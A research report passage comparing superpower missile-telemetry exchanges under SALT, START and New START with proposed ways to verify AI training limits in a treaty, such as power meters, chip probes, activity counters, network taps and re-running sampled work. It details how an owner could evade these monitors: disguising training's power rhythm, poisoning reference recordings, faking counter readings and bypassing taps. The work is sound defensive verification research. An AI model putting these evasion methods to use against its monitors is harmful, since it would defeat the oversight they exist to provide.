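The model also explains little about timing. Vaynman argues in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that political upheaval inside a rival state makes its intentions harder to predict. A government that had been sure the rival would cheat may then risk an agreement, but only with extensive monitoring. This fits START, which the two sides finished while the Soviet Union was in turmoil.

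### Four rival explanations

A simpler view is that governments shared the data their treaties required. In *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations*, a study from the PIR Center in Moscow, Semenov (2021) writes that START created its telemetry exchange specifically to verify throw-weight. In the New START talks, Russian negotiators saw no value in unlimited exchanges because they would not verify any provision of the new treaty. Russia was unwilling to share test data merely to build confidence, and had already rejected an American proposal to reduce START's verification system to confidence-building measures, including telemetry.

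The exchange of test data may have depended more on political relations than on the treaty limits, in which case it should have grown when relations improved and shrunk when they worsened. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, doubt that arms control depends on good relations, since the superpowers negotiated the INF Treaty in tense times and SALT I during détente. They also point out that Soviet violations, including telemetry encryption under SALT II, did not prevent later treaties.

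A third possibility is that each side's demand for the other's data depended on how much it could collect on its own. Better receivers and radars would reduce the need for the other side's tapes, and losing a listening station would increase it.

Finally, one side may have had more to lose by sharing data because it was testing more new missiles, as Russia argued in the New START talks. Collina reports in *START Stalls; Talks Continue* that in December 2009 Prime Minister Vladimir Putin suggested evening out the exchange by having the United States provide information about its missile defences in return for some about Russia's offensive weapons. The State Department rejected the idea the same day, saying that the treaty was the wrong place to address missile defence. The refusal suggests that Washington valued the secrecy of its own tests more than a fuller view of Russia's.

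### The explanations against the record

| Explanation | 1972: no rule on telemetry | 1979: ban on encryption that impeded verification | 1991: open broadcasts and tapes of nearly every test | 2010: at most five launches a year | 2023: no exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency–security trade-off | Fits. Satellites could count silos, so neither side had to open up. | Partly. Both had secrets to protect, but they signed without settling how open to be. | Fits, if both thought the remaining risk small. | Partly. It explains what they protected, but not why any exchange survived. | Fails. One launch of each side's own choosing revealed little. |
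| Limits required the data | Fits. The limits covered launchers. | Partly. Limits on throw-weight required data, but the rule was weak. | Fits. Throw-weight and the number of warheads tested both mattered. | Mostly fits. Those limits went, and so did most of the exchange. | Fails. The limits had not changed. |
| Political relations | Fails. Détente brought no sharing. | Partly. Relations were getting worse. | Fits. | Fails. Relations were improving. | Fits. |
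| Independent collection | Fits. Satellites were enough. | Fails. The United States had just lost its stations in Iran, yet accepted a weak rule. | Partly. The NRO wanted tapes as a backup. | Unclear. Newer sensors may have replaced the tapes. | Fails. There was no known change. |
| Unequal testing of new missiles | Does not apply. | Unclear. Both were developing missiles. | Weak. Both had recently tested new missiles. | Fits. | Fails. Each side could already leave out its new missiles. |

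The treaties' limits best explain the overall rise and fall. But SALT II limited throw-weight, launch-weight and reentry vehicles, so the Americans needed readable telemetry almost as much in 1979 as they did in 1991. They got only a qualified ban on encryption in SALT II, but nearly every telemetry tape under START. Something besides the limits must have changed between the two treaties, most likely the Soviet attitude to secrecy.

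The limits also cannot explain why New START kept any telemetry exchange. Semenov attributes this to American domestic politics. The US Senate regarded telemetry as an important confidence-building measure, and Russia could accept a few exchanges because they would not help the United States improve its missile defences. Coe and Vaynman's model does not cover this bargain, because in the model a state opens up only to show that it is complying.

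Poor relations are the only convincing explanation for the fall in 2023, when Russia was unwilling to meet even to choose the launches. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) argues that adversaries must be willing to negotiate before they can address the problem of sharing information safely. Yet relations had little visible effect in 2014, when the two sides kept exchanging data on one launch a year after Russia seized Crimea. Relations may matter mainly when they become bad enough to stop the meetings.

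### The change in Moscow

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union treated foreign inspection as spying. The best evidence of how this changed comes from memoirs and Politburo accounts that Coe and Vaynman collected in their appendix. By the mid-1980s, several Soviet agencies had concluded that earlier fears of inspections were exaggerated. In the late summer of 1986, Shevardnadze began arguing to military leaders that the American demands were "harmless enough".

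At a Politburo meeting that August, the diplomat Oleg Grinevsky argued that inspections of conventional forces would also let the Soviet Union learn about American ones. Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The political leaders overruled him. Shevardnadze later wrote that opposition to inspections had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies".

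Coe and Vaynman take this to mean that Soviet leaders came to see the trade-off as mild. But it also complicates their theory, because if the generals were protecting their own reputations, then some earlier Soviet refusals had little to do with what the United States might gain in a war. Coe and Vaynman model a state as a single decision-maker, but in this case the assessment of the danger depended on whether Gorbachev or the General Staff was making it.

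The Americans also reconsidered once the Soviet Union began to accept their proposals. The United States had sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. Early in the INF talks, Washington demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. When an agreement became likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to stealth technology and radar in the United States, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether.

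Early American positions on telemetry call for caution because the United States later changed its position. In 1977, Carter's advisers wanted to ban every form of telemetry denial. By December 1990, when the Soviet Union was ready to give up encryption, Scowcroft's colleagues were listing the data the United States wanted to withhold.

The Soviet evidence shows that Gorbachev's government was willing to overrule military objections to openness, which makes its acceptance of unencrypted tests easier to understand. But none of this evidence concerns telemetry directly, and it does not show who in Moscow decided to accept unencrypted tests, or why.

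### What neither side would trade

Both governments guarded information about reentry vehicles for decades. In 1964, when the United States was proposing a freeze on missile numbers, American officials worried that inspections to verify a ban on reentry vehicles "might disclose sensitive U.S. information on warhead or penetration aid characteristics". The Soviet encryption of 1978 and the exemptions in START and New START protected the same kind of information.

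This pattern helps distinguish between the explanations because data from the same flight were treated differently. Relations between the two countries were the same for every channel, so they cannot explain why the testing side had to label acceleration but could leave the reentry vehicle's readings unexplained. Unequal testing cannot explain the difference either, since a new missile's engine data were also new.

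The treaty's limits explain only part of the difference. Analysts needed acceleration data to estimate throw-weight, which START limited. But START also required each side to describe the format of engine readings that no limit depended on, while exempting the reentry vehicle's broadcast from this requirement. The reentry vehicle's weight mattered for counting warheads, but analysts could estimate it from the dispensing mechanism's acceleration, without the reentry vehicle's own signals.

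The trade-off fits this evidence well. Reentry data would help a rival build missile defences, and New START, signed after the treaty restricting such defences had ended, protected that data more completely than START had. But military habit could have had a similar effect, as the Air Force's 1972 encryption rule suggests.

### How far the evidence goes

START was an unusual treaty, so its history may be a poor guide to what rival states normally accept. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. START scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. The researchers attribute the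 highest scores mainly to political symmetry, since both superpowers had similar reasons and ability to demand rigorous checks.

The two START scores are almost the same even though the telemetry exchange shrank from nearly every flight to at most five. None of the six features in the score measures how much data each side hands over. New START could therefore rank as highly intrusive because of its inspections while revealing very little about how Russian missiles worked.

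Weaker arrangements are much more common. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all. They counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Their categories are rough. For example, they include SALT among the agreements that built up independent inspection, although SALT relied on each state's own satellites. Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so they are best read as first estimates.

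The telemetry record has five episodes between the same two states (counting Russia as the successor to the Soviet Union), which is too few to separate five explanations. In 1991, the treaty's limits, better relations and the change in Soviet attitudes all favoured sharing, so nobody can say how much the two states would have shared without any one of them. The episodes also influenced each other. START's negotiators had seen what went wrong with SALT II's single sentence on encryption and might have written more precise rules even if nothing else had changed.

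Most of the evidence about motives is American. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that internal Soviet discussions are "not readily available". Semenov's account of the New START talks was written in Moscow but draws heavily on leaked American diplomatic cables. A General Staff paper on why the Soviet Union agreed to stop encrypting telemetry would probably do more to settle the argument about 1991 than any further American document.

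## Which signals from AI computing could play the part of telemetry?

An AI agreement might cap the computation used to train any one model. The monitoring side would then need to know roughly how many arithmetic operations each model's training took. The agreement might also ban large training runs at declared sites (data centres that a state has reported to the other side) while still letting the chips there answer users' requests. To check that ban, the monitoring side would need to know what kind of work the chips were doing, but not the exact amount.

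Besides its cap of 10²⁴ operations, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues caps later rounds of training at 10²³, including further training of models that existed before the agreement. Checking compliance with these limits would require each model's training history, because its owner could train it in several stages or at several sites.

### Counting operations

Take an invented data centre with 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is about the speed of the H100, an AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. Over 90 days, the chips run at 40 percent of full speed on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they perform

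10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

If all of this went into one model, the owner exceeded the cap 31-fold.

The monitoring side can work out how many operations a training run used without learning the model's design. A model's parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it, and a token is a word or part of a word. A typical language model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token. Training adds a second pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations as the first, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and so would training a model with 100 billion parameters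 on 50 trillion tokens.

However, no one can tell from the total what the chips trained, or whether they trained anything. The owner could have trained 31 models that each stayed within the limit, or used the chips to answer questions for the three months. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) expects that such totals would not be enough to catch a state secretly developing or using AI. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the draft agreement and wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI.

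At a large site, a small error in the total matters. The invented data centre could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days at full speed, so a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only 1.3 percent of its capacity. The owner could hide such a run by reporting 40 percent utilisation when the true figure was 41.3 percent.

### Electricity use

The monitoring side could check the reported utilisation against the chips' electricity use. It would fit its own meter to the supply cables so that the owner could not edit the readings. But chips can do very different amounts of computation with the same amount of energy. The energy used per operation depends on the voltage, the number format, the values the chip is multiplying and where it stores them, and the owner controls all of these.

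Suppose the declared work consists of *N* operations that could honestly cost anywhere from *l* to *h* joules each. A cheating owner runs them at *l*, but the monitoring side has to accept an energy bill based on *h*. If the owner can also save *s* joules on cooling and idling, and each hidden operation costs *c* joules, the spare energy pays for

[*N*(*h* − *l*) + *s*] / *c*

hidden operations, as long as the chips have time to run them. With invented numbers, if 1,000 declared operations could cost between 1.0 and 1.4 joules each, hidden ones cost 0.8 and the owner saves nothing on cooling, there is energy for 500 hidden operations.

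Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derived this limit in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* and measured its terms on NVIDIA's A100 chips. They expressed the hidden work as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16. It can exceed one because hidden work can use 8-bit whole numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

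The worst case combines extremes that may never occur together, but the researchers also found a schedule that hid at least 41 percent of capacity. They reduced the limit on hidden work to 5.9 percent by giving the monitoring side more powers, such as repeating the declared work at chip settings it had observed. In the invented data centre, 5.9 percent of capacity is about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than four times the cap of 10²⁴. If newer chips behave similarly, electricity readings alone could not enforce that cap at a site of that size.

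Electricity is more useful for checking the ban, because power use follows a regular pattern during large training runs. About once a second, thousands of chips finish a round of calculation and exchange results, and their power use falls and then rises again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre with one meter on its supply, taking at least two readings a second. The paper's method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of one percent.

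The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that succeeded was drastically varying the amount of work in each round. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. The disguise also made training less efficient, requiring 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result in small-scale tests. These figures depend on how well the simulation matches a real data centre, which the researchers did not have. Other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger detection.

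*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, says that power-hungry work unrelated to AI could also defeat a site-wide meter, and recommends keeping such work out of AI data centres.

### Measuring the current to a single chip

A probe close to the chip can pick up much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply cables of an NVIDIA H200 and took about ten million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models during training and inference, as well as 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier used five seconds of data to distinguish training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's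 parameters.

The hardest of the four disguises to detect was to train only a small set of added parameters and run inference between updates. Without training examples of this disguise, the classifier caught it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

A classifier like this needs examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative in which the monitoring side records only permitted work and treats anything different as suspicious. On one H200 running a small model, the method caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

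The weak point is the reference recording, which the monitoring side makes on the owner's chips. In one test, Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The system then missed every stretch of a run in which training and inference shared the chip, and permitted work still raised no alarm. Testing the system with ordinary training would not have exposed the problem, because it still recognised ordinary training. The monitoring side would therefore need to know exactly what the chip was doing during the reference recording.

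A probe this close to the chip may also pick up secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers used physical emissions to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. In other studies, researchers reconstructed much of users' text from records of which internal parts of a model were active. This method works on models that send each token to only a few of their parts.

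A meter on the whole building would probably expose much less, mainly the size of the operation and when it is busy. Negotiators could also limit how often a probe takes readings, since Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier performed almost as well with one reading in 256. A slower probe might still capture something sensitive, however.

### Chip activity counters

AI chips already record their own power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data transfers. Rahman and Tajdari took nine such readings once a second on nine types of NVIDIA chip, in 1,404 runs of different workloads. Their classifier distinguished training from all other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy.

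They also ran a five-round contest, inventing new disguises and then retraining the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the evader knew how the classifier worked and could, for example, pause training whenever the classifier began to detect it. When disguises of this kind were missing from its training data, the final classifier detected 43 to 87 percent of the disguised runs. It did better when several chips trained a model together, detecting at least 99.6 percent of disguised runs on machines with up to eight chips. This is encouraging for the ban, since a large run needs thousands of chips, but the study included no tests near that scale.

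False alarms could be a problem at a large site. The classifier mistook other work for training 3.06 percent of the time. At that rate, it would flag about 300 of the hypothetical data centre's 10,000 chips at any moment, even if the owner was obeying the rules. The monitoring side would have to look for groups of chips that the classifier flagged together for hours.

Counters could also help with the cap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building meters into chips to count clock cycles or other signs of activity. The monitoring side could add up the results without seeing the model.

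The readings contain no weights, training data or code, so they reveal little beyond how busy the chips are and roughly what they are doing. But the owner's software collects them, so the owner could fake them or replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-proof counters, a signed channel to the monitoring side and protected monitoring software. Kimpson and colleagues note that the protected hardware and firmware this requires do not yet exist.

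According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, chips can already prove to outsiders that they are genuine and have the latest security updates, and some can prove which code they are running in a protected area. But the proof is only as good as the manufacturer's security, and Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign intelligence agencies or its own government.

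The ban also works only if training continues to look different from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this difference may stop being a reliable boundary. Developers can now make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, so an owner might gain a forbidden capability without a large training run.

### Traffic between chips

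During training, chips constantly exchange intermediate results. *The Life of a Token* (2026) distinguishes this traffic from traffic between the chips and storage or the outside world, which includes training data and saved copies of the model. Heavy, regular traffic among thousands of chips is good evidence of a large training run, but it is not enough to determine the number of operations precisely, because that also depends on how much each chip calculates between exchanges.

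The monitoring side could collect this traffic with network taps, devices that copy what passes through a cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that optical taps on the links between chips would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the price of the data centre. There is so much traffic that the taps would probably have to copy random samples of it.

Raw traffic would expose more than any other signal. Links between chips carry the model's internal calculations, links to storage carry the weights and training data, and links to the outside carry users' questions and the answers. Owners are unlikely to give a rival a copy of this traffic, so current designs send the monitoring side only fingerprints of it.

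An owner could evade the taps with an unrecorded cable or a radio link, or by hiding data in the timing of ordinary messages. Newer training methods also let distant groups of chips exchange results less often, which makes the traffic less distinctive. MIRI's *Summary* of its verification work lists progress in such distributed training as one reason indirect methods are hard to secure against a determined cheat.

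### Fingerprints of model files

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code completely, and there is no practical way to reconstruct the file from the code. An owner could therefore share fingerprints of every saved version of a model without revealing the model. The other side would learn at most how many versions there were and when the owner saved them.

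If the owner registers a model's fingerprint and later shows the model to an inspector, the inspector can confirm that it is the same version. This helps enforce a rule that developers must test a model before using it. A single fingerprint doesn't show how many operations the training took, but a series of them can help verify the cap on operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* describes a proposal to save snapshots of the weights throughout training. An inspector could then choose two neighbouring snapshots, repeat the training between them and check whether the result matches the later one.

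The owner can cheat by registering one model and running another, since a list of fingerprints cannot prove that no other file exists. To counter this, Cankaya suggests requesting randomly chosen pieces of the data a machine should have in memory. A late response would suggest that the machine had fetched the data from elsewhere. The monitoring side could also fill all the spare memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments on filling memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that response times can reveal which server in a data centre holds the data.

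### Repeating a sample of the work

An inspector can learn exactly what a computation was by repeating it, but needs the model and its inputs. Most of Cankaya's paper is about how to make such repetition possible between two states that do not trust each other's chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes taps on the links between a group of chips and the outside. The taps calculate fingerprints of the traffic, and only the fingerprints leave the building. An optical splitter gives the chips' owner a copy of everything the taps send, so the owner can check that they send only fingerprints. The owner keeps the original data and a record of what each part of the traffic was for.

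Later, the monitoring side picks some fingerprints at random. The owner brings the matching data and the model to a sealed room inside the data centre. The room holds at least three separate sets of computers: one trusted by the owner, one by the monitoring side and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the fingerprints, repeats the computation and looks for forbidden uses. A verdict leaves the room only if all the sets agree.

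A few random checks can be enough to catch cheating, for the same reason that ten inspections a year could deter it under New START. Suppose that 10²⁴ of the invented data centre's 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 3.2 percent, belonged to a forbidden run that the owner had recorded as something else. If every check of false work exposes it, the chance that 100 random checks of equal amounts of computation all miss the run is 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 4 percent. The electricity readings could not have exposed a run of this size. A larger data centre would not need more checks if the forbidden share stayed the same.

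Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round off their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The owner therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided up the work and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya has reproduced the arithmetic exactly for a model with four billion parameters, using slow, experimental software.

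A leak from the sealed room would also do the most damage, because the room contains complete models and users' data next to computers that the rival supplied. Even a deliberate fault could pass on one bit, since the other side would notice that no verdict had arrived. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, after which the two sides would investigate.

The room might become unnecessary if zero-knowledge proofs improve. These show mathematically that someone performed a computation correctly, without revealing the private data behind it. They are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens once.

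Cankaya's design suits inference better than training. A group of a few hundred chips can answer questions by itself, and the questions and answers pass through the taps. A large training run may involve the whole data centre, so the monitoring side would have to draw the boundary around all of it or tap the much faster links inside it. A hidden run that sent nothing across the boundary would leave no fingerprints to sample. To find it, the monitoring side would have to check whether the declared work accounted for all the chips' time and memory.

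### How much of this exists

No one has built a complete system. The workload classifiers have worked on at most eight real chips at a time, and the building-wide meter has worked only in simulation. Companies already sell network taps, and the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses them to keep records for regulators. Researchers at Rice University have built a programmable switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya thinks a treaty would need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

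The field is also small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on what a first working version should include. They were short of money and engineers, and found almost no one in China working on treaty verification.

Baker and colleagues recommend combining several methods so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. The six methods are security features in the chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, but they depend on how loyal the staff are and how well they lie.

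The draft agreement could also take effect before tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring is ready. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and the monitoring would later reduce the need for inspections.

None of the five signals would help at a data centre that the monitoring side did not know about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's proposal, raised this objection. Cankaya agreed that finding secret sites was very important but treated it as a separate, mainly political problem.

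Scher and colleagues would search for existing chips through supply records, intelligence and electricity use. Outside monitored sites, they would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or five years at 40 percent utilisation. An owner might try to go faster by linking many small groups of chips, so the draft counts chips working on the same job as one group, wherever they are.

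## Where does the telemetry precedent hold for AI compute, and where does it fail?

Researchers who design verification for AI agreements often cite nuclear arms control but seldom mention telemetry. *If you can't trust then verify*, an online essay about Cankaya's proposal, explains that the comparison rests mainly on tracking one scarce resource, either fissile material or chips. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) includes the START treaties among its five case studies and covers their inspections, satellites and data exchange without mentioning telemetry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes adapting START's permanent monitoring of factory gates to stop anyone from removing chips from a data centre.

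Two works discuss telemetry. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that states checked the exchanged flight data by other means, and that START's bans on concealment made it harder to hand over fabricated data. But Baker draws lessons for AI from inspections and nuclear materials accounting. Scher and colleagues directly compare telemetry sharing with AI verification, in one short paragraph of the notes to their draft agreement. They cite START's sharing of "almost all telemetry data" and suggest that some states might use "analogous methods", building on the records that cloud companies already keep of their customers' workloads.

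None of these works compares each telemetry rule in SALT II and START with AI proposals. The comparisons below are this report's own, except for points credited to a work by name.

### Naming the data in advance

SALT II did not list the data it protected, partly because the Americans feared that a list would reveal what they could intercept. This fear matters much less for AI, because the monitoring side would get most of its data from meters and taps that both sides had agreed to install. A list of readings would therefore reveal little about its satellites or spies. It would need to keep secret only how it searched for undeclared sites.

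The draft agreement specifies what a state must report before a training run of more than 10²² operations: all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the operations. It is vaguer about the routine monitoring of chips, listing methods that inspectors "may" use and letting a technical body choose among them. This flexibility makes sense because AI changes quickly. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, while the 1997 protocols on chemical weapons still largely work. START's negotiators found a workable compromise when they put the list in the treaty and let a commission amend the technical details.

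A list also needs a rule for what happens when the two sides disagree. Russia ended the New START exchange simply by not attending the meetings. Under the draft AI agreement, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off, so a state that boycotted the exchange would risk losing the use of its chips. However, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so either one might withhold data and then block the order to switch off its chips. The negotiators could prevent this by writing the required data and the penalty into the treaty.

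### Separating the evidence from the secrets

A long list of required disclosures can be as hard to accept as a vague one. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recommends starting with an agreement on what to share, "covering model weights, code, training data, and logs", with privacy protections. That list includes nearly everything a developer owns, whereas START required each side to explain only acceleration, separations and releases, a small part of what was on the telemetry tapes.

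Whether negotiators can make a similar separation for AI depends on the rule. They probably can for a ban on large training runs at declared sites, because a building's power use shows the pattern of training without showing what the model is learning. A cap on operations is harder to check, since the most exact method is to repeat some of the work, which requires the model. Rules about a model's capabilities are harder still. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a detector that inspectors used under the INF Treaty to tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by their neutron emissions, and notes that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour before it happens.

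For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, Scher and colleagues largely abandon separation. The technical body's staff would have supervised access to the code and data, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. This would protect large files better than ideas, because an inspector could easily remember a clever training method but not a trillion numbers. New START protected reentry vehicles more strictly by letting inspectors see them only under covers.

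### Keeping protected channels honest

A cheater can use any exemption to hide violations. START let each side withhold the decryption key for a reentry vehicle's signals, so it also barred them from using those signals to send data about the missile's engines.

The draft AI agreement has exemptions that need similar protection against abuse. It allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. It also lets the technical body approve larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. A state could move a forbidden run to a military site or describe it as medical research.

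The best equivalent of START's rule would be to make the protected site physically unsuitable for the forbidden work. Scher and colleagues note that with 2025 methods, training needs much faster links between chips than inference does. They would let the technical body restrict those links. Inspectors could then examine the cables at a military data centre without reading the data they carry. This check would become less reliable as developers learned to train models over slower connections, which is one reason the draft also restricts research into such training.

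This lesson doesn't work for exemptions based on purpose. A medical model and a general one may run on the same chips with the same cables, and only the code and data show the difference. Negotiators who wanted to follow START would exempt places and equipment rather than purposes.

### Checking what the owner hands over

Under START, the Americans could check a Soviet tape against their own recording of the broadcast. Cankaya's design for AI allows the same kind of check, using the taps' fingerprints instead of a recording.

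The fingerprints would allow a more complete check than START did, because they would cover everything that crossed the tapped cables, while the Americans could check only the parts of a flight that their receivers had caught. Analysts could also repeat a computation and compare the results, which was impossible with a missile flight.

The United States intercepted Soviet telemetry with receivers on its own ships and satellites, whereas taps on AI compute would be in the owner's building. If the owner bypassed a tap, the monitoring side would have little to check the tap's records against. It could estimate the site's electricity use and heat output from outside, or hear from a whistleblower, but these are much cruder checks than an intercepted broadcast.

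### Tying disclosure to a limit

In the debate over New START, the Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) argued that a treaty should contain a verification measure only if it helps to check one of the treaty's limits. A wish for more intelligence was not a good enough reason. An expert quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly said that the limits should determine the verification rules. New START nevertheless kept telemetry provisions without a limit to justify them. Baker cites chief American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller's account that some senators had insisted on them.

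For AI, this lesson holds as long as the limit is narrow. Under a cap on operations, the monitoring side can justify counting operations, but it has no reason to find out who is using a model or what they ask it. But Scher and colleagues would also restrict large training runs to an approved list of techniques, and inspectors cannot check that without reading the code. Under that agreement, a state would have to reveal a great deal even if it disclosed only what the limits required.

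A compute limit may also stop serving its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that even if monitors can prove that training used fewer than a certain number of operations, someone still has to show that this number addresses the danger. As training methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same number of operations. Negotiators might respond by lowering the cap or limiting something else, and either change could require new disclosures. START's limit on throw-weight was more stable because it directly limited the payload that missiles could carry.

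### Signals that stay inside the building

Foreign receivers were already picking up missile telemetry before any treaty was signed, and a state could not hide it without doing something the other side could detect. SALT I could therefore rely on a promise not to conceal. A data centre's useful signals travel along cables inside a guarded building, so they stay hidden even if the owner does nothing to conceal them.

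A ban on concealment would still help to find data centres. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. In the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, all seven bans on concealment and all ten promises not to interfere with national technical means are in agreements between two states, but the researchers suggest that a wider AI treaty should include a promise of this kind. Such a promise would still leave the monitoring side in about the same position as in 1972, able to count large buildings without knowing what was happening inside. Learning more would require an agreement that compels owners to produce logs of how they had used their machines, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

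AI negotiators would therefore have to begin with the kind of cooperation that the superpowers reached only in 1991, after decades of monitoring each other's tests. Baker advises building a limited system first and expanding it later, as happened with nuclear inspections. This seems sensible, since neither side has the long experience with the other's signals that American analysts had by the time of START.

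The difference would also matter if an agreement broke down. When Russia suspended New START, the United States lost the telemetry tapes but could still observe tests with its own receivers and radars. If a state disconnected the meters in its data centres, the monitoring side would immediately stop receiving data from inside them.

### Occasional tests and constant computing

In a busy year such as 1978, the Soviet Union launched about a hundred long-range missiles. Each test was a separate event, and officials could discuss a suspicious one individually. Data centres, by contrast, run continuously. The simulated power meter described earlier classified five minutes of data at a time, with a false-alarm rate of one percent. With 288 such periods in a day, a compliant data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, or roughly a thousand a year. A diplomatic commission could not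 discuss them all, so the two sides would need to agree in advance how many alarms, over what period, would justify an inspection.

Constant computing also helps the monitoring side. A missile test lasts about half an hour, and if a receiver fails during that time, the data are lost. A large training run may last for months, and a cheater has to avoid detection throughout.

Arms control has better models for the daily work of watching data centres than the exchange of telemetry tapes, because other arrangements involve constant monitoring. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory and watched the vehicles that left it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and collects over a million pieces of encrypted data.

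### A description of a missile and a copy of a model

A full set of telemetry could help a rival understand a missile, but the rival would still have to design, build and test its own, which might take years. By contrast, anyone who copies a model's weights and has suitable chips and software can run the model the same day, so a single serious leak could do more harm than all the tapes exchanged under START.

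The size of the weights gives some protection against copying. A model with 500 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 8 × 10¹² bits of weights. A meter that takes two 16-bit readings a second sends 32 bits a second, so even if a spy made every bit carry part of the model, copying it would take about 7,900 years. A faulty network tap that leaked a billion bits a second could do it in a little over two hours. Negotiators could therefore protect the weights by limiting how much data any monitoring device can send.

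A slow connection would not protect short secrets. A 256-bit encryption key would fit into eight seconds of the meter's output, and a useful idea about training might fit into a few pages. The slow connection makes such leaks less likely only if the two sides also control what the device measures.

The United States would probably have more to lose than China from the same monitoring, because China is behind in developing the most advanced models and the hardware to run them, according to a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank (NIPP (2026)). Russia solved a similar problem under New START by choosing which launches to share telemetry from. An AI agreement could not let developers choose which training runs to reveal, because a run they left out might violate the agreement.

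### Private owners

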